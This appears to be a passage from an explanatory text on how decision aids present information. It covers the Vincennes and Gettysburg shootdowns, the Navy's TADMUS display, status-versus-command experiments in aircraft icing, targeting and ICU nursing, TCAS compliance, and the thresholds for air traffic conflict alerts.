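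At 06:50 one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the captain and his staff directed the fight.

The table compares the Aegis record with what the crew said at the time or remembered afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | What the crew said or remembered |
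|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | – | An operator marks the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | The identification supervisor looks for it in the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | A radio warning gives the correct altitude; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
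| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | A radio warning gives the correct altitude; two operators remember a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | One operator remembers 7,800 feet and 450 knots |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | The identification supervisor remembers 7,800 feet, 445 knots and a descent |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | The missiles leave; the tactical information coordinator remembers 10,000 feet and falling |
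| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | The first missile hits |

The aircraft kept climbing. Crew members gave its altitude in the warnings they broadcast to it, first as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Yet less than two minutes after the last figure, the captain heard that the aircraft was descending.

The reports about speed were partly correct. The aircraft sped up from 232 to 385 knots, as an airliner does after take-off, but stayed well below the 445 or 450 knots that some of the crew remembered.

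The captain's air-defence adviser also told him that the aircraft had veered off its route to attack. Its recorded course varied only between 202 and 211 degrees. By the end it was not even heading straight for the ship. When it was ten miles away, on a bearing of 10 degrees from Vincennes, a course of 190 degrees would have taken it overhead. On its recorded course of 211 degrees, it would have passed a stationary ship at a distance of

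10 × sin(211° − 190°) ≈ 3.6 miles

Nothing in the record supports the report that the aircraft turned to attack. The figure does not prove that the aircraft was harmless, because an attacker could also pass at that distance.

Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. His superior had agreed that he could engage the aircraft at 20 miles if it ignored the warnings, but Rogers waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. According to Fogarty, the altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45. Rogers turned the firing key 20 seconds later. The investigators' list of recorded circuits does not include the internal voice circuit that carried these reports, so the evidence for what Rogers heard is mainly testimony.

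### What the displays showed

The captain and his senior staff sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed ships and aircraft as symbols on a map, with a line for course and speed and room for a label of up to 24 characters, but they could not show an aircraft's altitude. At 06:50 an operator labelled the airliner "F-14".

To find the altitude, someone had to "hook" the aircraft at a console by moving a cursor onto its symbol or typing its four-digit track number. A small text display then listed its altitude among about ten other items, such as position, course and identification codes. Rogers had hooked the gunboats, and he normally left the text display to his operators because he thought they were better trained to read it.

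The display showed altitude as a single number, with no indication of whether it was rising. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), who designed a new display for the Navy, describe the direction of altitude change as critical for judging whether an aircraft is a threat in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They note that officers using conventional displays had to infer it. In its last minute the airliner gained roughly 300 feet every ten seconds. An operator who saw 12,370 feet and looked again ten seconds later would have seen about 12,650. To recognise a climb, he had to remember the first number while listening to a crowded voice circuit and looking at other aircraft.

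The system's data was correct but in the wrong form for the captain. He needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and the system provided only a series of altitudes. Someone had to retrieve the altitudes, compare them and tell him the result.

One of the large screens also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was about 3.4 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers had seen other airliners keep to the centre line, so he took the distance as evidence that this aircraft was not an airliner. A band drawn to scale would have shown that it was inside the corridor, but would not have changed his belief that airliners flew down the middle.

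The military code came from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft by radio and reads the code its transponder returns. The airliner was answering on Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor saw a code on Mode II, a military mode, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected ("hooked") the airliner on his display when it was over Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airport unless he moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

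Nobody could confirm where the code came from. If Fogarty was right, the supervisor received a genuine reply from one aircraft and attributed it to another. The ship's central computers never linked a Mode II code to the airliner, but the supervisor was reading a separate display.

### The track-number explanation

None of this explains why people reported a descent. Rogers later offered an explanation that involves another correct answer about the wrong aircraft.

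American and allied ships shared their tracks over a radio data link, and each track had a number so that everyone could refer to the same aircraft. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators to the change. At 06:51 a British ship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and passed on a track now numbered 4474, which belonged to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

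Rogers gave his account to Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain writing a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), reports that Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and an operator typed in the old number. The system returned correct data on the other aircraft, an American A-6 attack jet descending at 459 knots. Dotterway compared the altitudes, ranges and speeds in the crew's testimony with the recorded ones, and concluded that the comparison supported Rogers's account and that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought.

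Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, presents the mix-up as fact in the narrative *The Fog of War*. The article *The Vicennes incident* instead examines it as one possible explanation.

There is some support for this on the tapes. At 06:52 someone at one console hooked track 4474, the jet, for five seconds. It was then flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 and 450 knots that crew members later attributed to the airliner. Dotterway lists the jet's altitude at that moment as 11,900 feet. Another operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, although it was then at 8,400. If he had picked up the jet's altitude and then read the airliner's true altitude of about 10,000 feet, he would have thought the airliner was descending when it was not. This is speculation, because the tapes show the jet's data at a different console.

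Fogarty found that the airliner's new number, 4131, had not referred to two aircraft at once during these minutes, and he concluded that no "crossover" had occurred on the link. That rules out one kind of computer fault, but a person could still have typed the old number, 4474. The timing is a bigger problem for Rogers's account. Track 4474 had disappeared from the system by about 06:53:40, 40 seconds after the five-second look. The wrong altitude reports to the captain began at about 06:53:45 and continued after that. One look at the wrong track might have started the confusion, but it could not explain the new altitudes reported each time the airliner came a mile closer.

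The tapes cannot settle the question, because they do not record what the captain, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer did at their own consoles. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation under which his crew's reports were accurate. The mix-up is still a plausible source of the wrong speed and perhaps of the first mention of a descent.

Fogarty suggested another mistake, which fits the later reports better. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept giving updates over the captain's circuit, may have confused distance with altitude, or listeners may have taken the distances he called out for altitudes. The coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. Reading 12, 11 and 10 miles as thousands of feet would give exactly that rate. He also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. These matches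 suggest that he read the wrong line, but they don't prove it.

Some of the wrong altitudes may have entered people's memories after the missiles hit. A supervisor of the ship's air controllers remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. According to Fogarty, the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell into the sea. The same figure appeared in the ship's message about the engagement that day.

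### Stress, expectation and the USS Sides

The investigators' main explanation was psychological. Because the tapes and testimony disagreed so badly, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They pointed to stress, fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit a story they already believe. Once the coordinator had accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 coming to attack, he expected it to descend. He also thought the officer in charge of the ship's air-defence team was weak, so he took the lead himself, and by the end he was shouting.

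The air-defence adviser had a text display in front of him, but he passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he had worked with and considered reliable. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region and reviewed the report, wrote that a quick look would have shown him a rising altitude. However, a single look would have shown only the current altitude, about 12,000 feet, which might have made him doubt the reports. He would have needed a second look to see that the aircraft was climbing.

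The console records also suggest that the team was busy. The officer in charge of air defence repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons when he tried to select a missile. Another operator pressed a request button more than 20 times in about two minutes, but it had no effect because the officer had not completed an earlier step. Struggling with the controls leaves people less attention for other tasks, such as comparing altitudes.

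The closest comparison is USS Sides, whose crew tracked the same airliner and saw it climb. Some identified it as a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims, and others shouted that it was a commercial aircraft. The captain, David Carlson, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He reasoned that it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, and similar flights had been harmless. Cox adds that Carlson aimed his missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction and got none. Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had the better picture.

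The crew of the Sides got the right answer from the numbers, which counts against blaming the display alone. But they were not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not coming towards them, so they had attention to spare for remembering and comparing altitudes. As cognitive load theory would predict, a poor presentation did little harm in the easier situation. The comparison is still weak evidence, because the two ships differed in captain, crew and danger as well as workload.

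The display and stress explanations are therefore compatible. Stress and gunfire left operators with less attention, and the text display took more attention to read than an arrow would have. Operators could then rely on what they expected instead of what the display showed. An operator who expected a descent would have found it harder to report one if a large upward arrow had been on the screen in front of everyone. He might still have done so, and the evidence does not show how likely that is.

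A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computers alone. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He argued that Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was closing on his ship during a battle and did not answer warnings. Crowe believed it could have attacked even at 13,000 feet and nine miles away.

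### Recommended changes and the TADMUS display

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and no reviewer blamed the captain, but both Fogarty's report and Crowe's review recommended design changes. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, and an IFF setting that makes the listening zone follow a hooked aircraft. Crowe proposed that the large screens also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. After watching a partial reconstruction of the shootdown, he wrote that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, on a screen that did not force him to look back and forth. Fogarty also recommended exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners, and a study of stress in ships with systems like Aegis.

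The Navy then began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One part developed training for teams, and another developed a display for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who decide whether a ship fires.

The researchers first studied how experienced officers made such decisions. In 87 percent of the exchanges about the situation, officers matched events to a familiar pattern. In 12 percent, they built a new story to explain the facts. When they chose an action, they nearly always (94 percent) recognised a standard tactic that applied.

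Morrison and colleagues also tested experienced officers with existing displays in a simulator, in crowded and ambiguous situations near a coast. The officers made several of the errors suspected on Vincennes. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept to their first judgement of a threat after new information had arrived. Morrison and colleagues attribute the confused numbers and directions to limits of short-term memory. These tests are the best evidence for attributing the errors on Vincennes to the display, because officers mixed up climbs and descents even outside combat. However, the scenarios put them under time pressure, so the tests don't fully separate the effects of the display from those of stress.

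The new display used data that the ship already had. Its designers decided that it should not filter the data or process them much, and should leave as many decisions as possible to the officers. In the terms of the 2000 framework, they mostly changed the form of the information and kept the level of automation low. The display had several parts:

- A summary of each selected aircraft, with an arrow for rising, steady or falling altitude.
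- A side view that plotted altitude against distance, replayed the aircraft's path so far, and marked how far its weapons and the ship's own could reach. Putting altitude and distance into one picture follows the proximity compatibility principle.
- A row of buttons for the most urgent aircraft, each with its main data, so that officers could follow several without hooking them.
- A timeline of the actions that the ship's battle orders called for, which also showed those already taken.
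- A list of the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, together with the assumptions behind it.

The list of evidence explained the system's own assessment of the threat, so it changed more than the form of the information. It was meant to make officers notice facts that did not fit. For the airliner, such a list might have shown the steady climb and the absence of radar signals next to the military code.

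Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert teams. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with its usual displays alone and two with the new display added, in varied order so that practice would not favour either condition. The missions involved many aircraft in a short time, many of them hard to identify. Observers checked once a minute where the officers were looking, and found them using the new display in 66 percent of the checks.

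With the new display, the teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. They identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Morrison and colleagues infer that the officers had better situation awareness, which contributed to greater confidence and lower workload.

The experiment tested the display as a whole, so the altitude arrow's contribution is unknown. The tested version also contained a part that the officers disliked and the designers later dropped. Each team used the new display alongside its usual screens, so some of the benefit may have come from having an extra screen. The three main results do not include mistaken attacks on harmless aircraft, the error made on Vincennes. A team that defends itself more often against real threats is better protected, but it may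 still make that error.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook an American F/A-18 fighter for an anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea as it returned to its aircraft carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, made public in December 2025, criticised the captain's decision and the crew's preparation, but also found faults in the systems that should have helped the ship recognise friendly aircraft. A better display of the existing data could have helped on Vincennes, where anyone who selected the right track would have found the right altitude. Gettysburg also needed working identification equipment, because a clearer display would have shown the same faulty information.

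## In-flight icing experiments: the same assessment shown as a status or as a command

The crew of Vincennes had to work out from a series of altitudes what the airliner was doing, and then decide how to respond. A computer can help with either step. A status display, such as the altitude arrow the Navy tested afterwards, shows the situation and leaves the choice of action to the person. A command display shows what to do. If the computer has assessed the situation correctly, both displays are correct, and an engineer can often derive the command from the status with a simple rule. People may still respond to them differently. One of the most direct comparisons was made with pilots in simulated icing.

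### Ice on the wing and ice on the tail

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The airflow separates from its upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. Ice on the front edge makes the wing stall at a smaller angle. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power.

The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, normally holds the nose up by pushing the tail down. If ice makes the tailplane stall, this push weakens and the nose drops. A tail stall tends to happen on the approach to landing, when the pilot lowers the flaps, because the flaps change the angle at which the air reaches the tail. To recover, the pilot has to pull the nose up and raise the flaps. A stalled wing needs the nose pushed down instead, and the wrong response makes either stall worse. Close to the ground, the pilot may have only a few seconds to choose.

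Pilots have little information about ice on their aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey sent to 6,407 regional airline pilots, of whom 386 replied. Of those who replied, 93 percent relied mainly on looking for ice, but a pilot can't see the tail from the cockpit and may see little of the wing at night. An autopilot can also hide the early signs, because it corrects for the ice until it no longer can.

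An aircraft's instruments often contain useful evidence. In October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 rolled out of control in icing near Roselawn, Indiana, and crashed, killing all 68 people on board. Its flight recorder had stored 96 measurements, including the position of the ailerons, which control roll. According to Bragg and colleagues, these data were critical in finding the cause, but none of them helped the crew at the time. As on Vincennes, the machine recorded the relevant facts but did not present them in a form the crew could use.

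Bragg and colleagues wanted a computer to infer the effect of the ice from how the aircraft was flying. The computer could then show the pilot where the ice was or what to do about it.

The form of icing information also matters earlier, when a pilot is deciding how to avoid the ice. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* (Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman, 2000) reports a web experiment in which 230 pilots made better decisions with graphical displays than with text, and better still when the displays included a side view. This makes sense because icing usually occurs in a layer of cloud, which a pilot often escapes by climbing or descending, and a map seen from above can't show the layer's top and bottom.

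### Sarter and Schroeder's experiment

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that showed the appropriate response, and the baseline group had neither.

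Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches on instruments in a motion simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail, and four had no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking that pilots would feel in the airframe or the controls, so they had some evidence of their own about where the ice was. Across the approaches, the experimenters also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

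The aid was right 70 percent of the time. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than the baseline group when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. The loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, report that pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18 percent with a correct aid, and 89 percent with a wrong aid. These figures don't separate the status display from the command display, so they show the effect of having an aid but not the effect of its form.

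They do show how poor an aid with 70 percent reliability can be. If the percentages apply to all the approaches, the average rate of stalling with the aid was

0.70 × 18.1 + 0.30 × 88.9 ≈ 39 percent

which is higher than the 30 percent without it. To break even, the aid would have to be right a share p of the time, where

18.1p + 88.9(1 − p) = 30, so p ≈ 0.83

Even 83 percent may be too low. The calculation assumes that pilots would respond to a wrong assessment the same way no matter how often the aid was right, but people tend to trust a more reliable aid more.

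Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. This conclusion is somewhat broader than nine pilots per group can support, particularly since they extended it to medicine and space flight. It also concerns how much performance suffers when the aid is wrong. The published summary reports that both displays helped when the aid was right, and it reports no advantage for either.

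### Aircraft identification and targeting

William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had found much the same pattern in 1990, in *Status or Recommendation*. Participants in a simulated air-defence task had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. One group received the computer's identification of each aircraft, another received its recommendation, a third received both, and a fourth received neither. The aid helped in every form when it was correct, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among participants who had only the identification.

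Showing the status next to the recommendation, a natural compromise, did not protect people as the status alone did. People who saw both seem to have made less use of the status once they had a recommendation.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman varied the form and reliability of an automated aid. Their 18 participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One form of the aid, information automation, listed the possible pairings with the facts needed to compare them. The other three also ranked the pairings, with output ranging from a complete list in order of preference to a single recommended pairing. The aid was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

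Participants made decisions faster with correct help than when working by hand. When the aid was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more with any of the three ranked forms than with the plain information. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, its errors also reduced accuracy with the plain information.

| Experiment | Task | When the aid was right | When the aid was wrong |
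|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | Identify aircraft and decide whether to engage | Every form helped | Least loss with status alone |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Land an aircraft with ice on the wing or tail | Both forms helped | Both groups did worse than pilots without an aid, and the loss was particularly large with commands |
| Rovira and colleagues | Match friendly units to enemy targets | Faster decisions | More loss with ranked choices at 80 percent reliability, loss with every form at 60 percent |

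All three experiments found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, at least under some conditions. The Onnasch meta-analysis likewise found that losses after a breakdown were largest when automation crossed from analyzing information to choosing an action.

Status displays protected people from the aid's errors better in Rovira's experiment than in the icing experiment. Rovira's aid was 80 percent reliable, and participants given plain information coped relatively well with its errors. The icing aid was 70 percent reliable, and pilots shown a wrong status did worse than with no aid. The difference in reliability might explain this, but so might the tasks. Rovira's participants could check the computer's list against a map on the screen, while the pilots had to check the aid's assessment against vibrations they felt while trying to land.

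### How a command removes the reason to check

Suppose a pilot on approach sees a status display with the tail marked in red. She has to remember that ice on the tail calls for pulling up and raising the flaps. Thinking about a tail stall may also remind her of its symptoms, such as shaking in the control column. If she feels the shaking in the airframe instead, she has a reason to doubt the display before she acts on it.

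A pilot who is told to pull up and raise the flaps can act as soon as she has read the command. If the command is right, she saves the time she would have spent recalling the procedure had she been shown only the status, which may matter a great deal close to the ground. But the command takes longer to check than the status, because she must first work out that it is meant for a tail stall, then remember how a tail stall feels and compare that with what she feels now.

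Checking usually brings no visible benefit. If an aid is right in 14 of 20 approaches, a pilot who checks each command gets the same right answer in those 14 as a pilot who obeys at once, only a little later. Correct commands thus reward people for not looking at the evidence, and the habit can form long before the first error.

Crocoll and Coury offered a similar explanation. They suggested that people who received only the identification still had to work out the value of each possible action themselves, because the screen didn't show it.

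In Rovira's results, errors with the ranked forms did more harm when the aid had usually been right, as we would expect if correct advice teaches people to stop checking. The icing results fit this explanation less well. About six in 20 assessments were wrong, so Sarter and Schroeder's pilots never had a long run of correct ones, yet the errors still badly affected those given commands. Time pressure may be enough to stop people checking, even if they know that the aid is unreliable. The evidence in both cases is indirect because it shows what people decided, not what they looked at.

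The account may also explain why the status display gave so little protection in the icing experiment. Ice on the wing has one standard response and ice on the tail has another, so a trained pilot can go from "tail" to pulling up with little thought. When each status has only one possible action, a status display is nearly a command. It leaves more for the person to think about when the right action also depends on something the computer doesn't know. In the air traffic conflict, for instance, a controller who sees two aircraft marked in red still has to consider the thunderstorm.

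### Nurses with predictions and annotated evidence

*Empirically Derived Evaluation Requirements for Responsible Deployments of AI in Safety-Critical Settings*, published by Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods in June 2025, describes a much larger experiment in which the computer gave no commands. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others.

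All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers report that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate predictions and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages measure the change in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients, relative to working without AI. For example, if unaided nurses rated emergencies three points higher than other patients on average, a 60 percent gain would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 percent loss would close it, and a 120 percent loss would make the nurses slightly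 more worried about the patients who were in no danger.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone helped less when the AI was right and did less harm when it was wrong. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar. Rayo said that the bar overwhelmed any effect of the annotations, even where the highlighted data did not support the prediction.

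Showing the evidence therefore did not protect the nurses from a wrong prediction. The result resembles that of Crocoll and Coury's group that received both forms. In both experiments, people went with the computer's conclusion even though the supporting information was on the screen.

The prediction was a status display by the usual definition, because it described the patient and left the action to the nurse. But the nurse's task was to judge how worried to be, and the percentage supplied almost exactly that judgement. She only had to accept or reject the number, as she would with a command. The design question is therefore how much of the person's own judgement the output replaces, since a display can replace nearly all of it without recommending any action.

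Morey, Rayo and Woods think the predictions changed how participants interpreted the patient's data, not that participants were lazy or had knowingly handed the decision to the AI. They report that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. If they are right, skipped checks are only part of the problem, because someone who has seen "low risk" may examine the heart rate carefully and still find it less alarming than she otherwise would.

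The experiment has limits as evidence about hospitals. Most participants were undergraduates, and they judged records rather than patients in front of them. The largest gains and losses come from the cases where the AI was most accurate or most misleading, so they are weak evidence of its average effect on a ward, which would depend on how often it makes misleading errors. But the experiment had 462 participants, far more than any of the three earlier experiments, and the effects were large in both directions.

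A different addition to the display, the aid's current confidence, worked better for pilots dealing with icing. In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw how confident it was at each moment. The pilots who saw the updated confidence stalled significantly less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A confidence reading shows a pilot directly when to be suspicious, whereas annotations show a nurse which data to consider but leave her to judge what they imply about the prediction. The reading can do this only if the aid's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong.

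Reading a status display takes attention, and pilots already have a lot to look at on approach. Bragg and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 24 pilots tested vibrations on the skin to convey the onset, location and severity of icing, with promising results. Touch might let pilots take in the status without looking away from other instruments, which would make reading time less important in choosing between a status and a command.

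### When a command is faster and safer

A general rule to show the status and leave out the command would remove the most important part of TCAS, the collision avoidance system in the Überlingen accident. TCAS uses both forms. Its traffic advisory draws attention to a nearby aircraft on a small map, which shows its relative altitude and whether it is climbing or descending. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory gives an instruction such as "climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest.

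The status can suggest the wrong action even when it is correct. Suppose that a pilot is flying level at 10,000 feet, and an aircraft 600 feet above her is descending at 40 feet per second and will pass her in 25 seconds. Its position suggests that she should descend, but by the time it passes it will be at 9,600 feet. If she reacts after five seconds and descends at 25 feet per second, she will be at 9,500 feet, 100 feet from the other aircraft. If she climbs at the same rate, she will be at 10,500 feet, 900 feet from it. The correct command is therefore to climb, but a pilot who checks it by glancing at the map may reject it because the other aircraft is still above her.

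A status display also cannot ensure that two pilots on a collision course choose opposite directions. Both could see an accurate map, sensibly decide to descend, and collide. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who flies against the instruction undoes this coordination, as happened over Überlingen, where one crew obeyed the controller instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, which Flight Safety Foundation quotes, therefore calls an immediate and correct response essential and adds that a crew that does not respond takes on responsibility for separation.

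In an early trial of TCAS, pilots began to manoeuvre within the five seconds allowed in 58 of 59 cases. They did less well with preventive advisories, which only require a pilot to avoid certain manoeuvres, such as climbing. In 9 of 19 such cases, the pilots changed altitude unnecessarily. They treated a correct instruction about what not to do as an instruction to act, so even a command can present correct information in the wrong form.

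*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that pilots often did not fly resolution advisories correctly. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* reports that EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, ranks advisories that pilots do not follow among its top five operational hazards. The icing experiment mainly exposed overreliance, but underuse is the more pressing problem for TCAS, so making its commands easier to question could increase the danger.

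The choice between the two forms can be written as a comparison. Let p be the share of assessments that are correct, b the number of accidents per 100 cases that a command prevents, compared with a status display, when the assessment is correct, and h the number that it adds when the assessment is wrong. A command is better if

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (b + h)

If a command prevented 5 accidents per 100 when right and caused 20 more per 100 when wrong, the aid would have to be right more than 80 percent of the time to prevent more accidents than it caused. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured the benefit and the harm together well enough for a designer to rely on them. But the comparison shows how TCAS differs from the icing aid. A TCAS command has a large benefit when right, because pilots can't coordinate in time without it, and TCAS is right far more than 70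 percent of the time. For the icing aid, the published results don't show that commands helped more than the status when the assessment was correct, so there is little evidence of a benefit to offset the extra harm when it was wrong.

Bragg and colleagues use a simpler test, preferring a command when the pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. The test gives conflicting advice for a stall on approach, because the pilot has almost no time and a wrong response can crash the aircraft. If an aid detected the ice ten minutes earlier, the pilot could read a status display, check it against other evidence and leave the icing conditions before a stall began, which would avoid much of the conflict.

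## Air traffic conflict alerts: warnings that are correct but too frequent

Even when every warning an air traffic controller receives is correct, the warnings can come so often that they help very little. The best-documented case is the Conflict Alert, which flashes on the radar screen in American control facilities when a computer predicts that two aircraft will soon be too close together.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes the rule behind the alert. The computer projects the flight paths of two aircraft over a fixed period, called the look-ahead time, and calculates the distance between them at each projected position. It gives an alert if any of these distances is at or below the required separation. Real programs are more complex because they also allow for noise in the radar data and for turns already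 under way.

The rule doesn't account for what the pilots and the controller intend to do. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards the same navigation point from opposite directions, and one is due to turn 20 degrees to the left in 12 seconds. Their current paths conflict, so the computer gives an alert. The planned turn then removes the conflict, although nobody has responded to the alert.

### False, unneeded and needed alerts

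In air traffic control, a false alert comes from bad data. For example, the radar may show two symbols for one aircraft, and the computer then warns that they are about to collide. The alert about the turning aircraft follows its rule and uses correct data, but the controller does not need to act. Researchers usually call this a nuisance alert. A needed alert warns the controller, in time to act, of a danger that she has missed or underestimated.

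A correct alert can be unneeded for many reasons. The controller may already be giving the instruction that will solve the problem, or the alert may repeat one they have already considered. The aircraft may be another controller's responsibility, or one pilot may have agreed to keep the other aircraft in sight. In all these cases, the alert's form is wrong because the timing or amount of information doesn't suit the decision the controller has to make.

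Researchers don't use the term "false alarm" consistently, so two studies can report very different shares of false alerts in similar traffic. In signal detection theory, a general account of how people and machines distinguish signals from noise, a false alarm is any alert given when no real event was coming. That includes an alert about an aircraft that isn't there and an alert about two aircraft that were about to turn away from each other. An alert about a real conflict counts as a hit, even if the controller is already resolving the conflict and doesn't need the alert.

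### Why most alerts about rare events are unneeded

The hit rate of an alerting system is the share of real events that set it off. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. The base rate is how common real events are among all the cases that the system examines. Together they determine the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are followed by a real event:

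positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a real conflict, and that the system has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Then

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

so about 9 percent of the alerts are real. As with the mammogram, counts make this easier to see. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are real conflicts, and 99 of them set off an alert. Of the 99,900 harmless cases, 999 also set off an alert. A controller who receives all 1,098 alerts has a real conflict in 99 of them.

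The system classifies 99 percent of cases correctly, so an engineer could truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. A controller who concluded that an alert has a 99 percent chance of being real would be making the same mistake as Eddy's physicians. Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock made the same point about car warning systems in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, a conference volume edited by Mark Scerbo and Mustapha Mouloua.

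### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the amount of evidence the system requires before it alerts. Designers can raise it to reduce unneeded alerts, but the system will then miss more real events. The table continues the example of 100,000 cases with 100 real conflicts and varies only the threshold. It assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in both harmless and real cases, with equal spread.

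| Threshold | Real conflicts caught | Real conflicts missed | Alerts in harmless cases | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 94 | 6 | 100 | 48% |
| Very high | 82 | 18 | 10 | 89% |

Each time designers lower the alert threshold, they add more unneeded alerts for each extra conflict caught. Lowering it from very high to high catches 12 more conflicts but adds 90 unneeded alerts, or about 8 per conflict. Going from high to medium catches 5 more but adds 899, or about 180 per conflict. The last step catches one more conflict and adds almost 4,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an unneeded alert is compared with a missed conflict. A missed conflict can kill hundreds of people, so designers of air traffic alerts choose a low threshold. To catch more conflicts without adding unneeded alerts,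 they would need a system that is better at telling conflicts from safe situations, for example by using flight plans.

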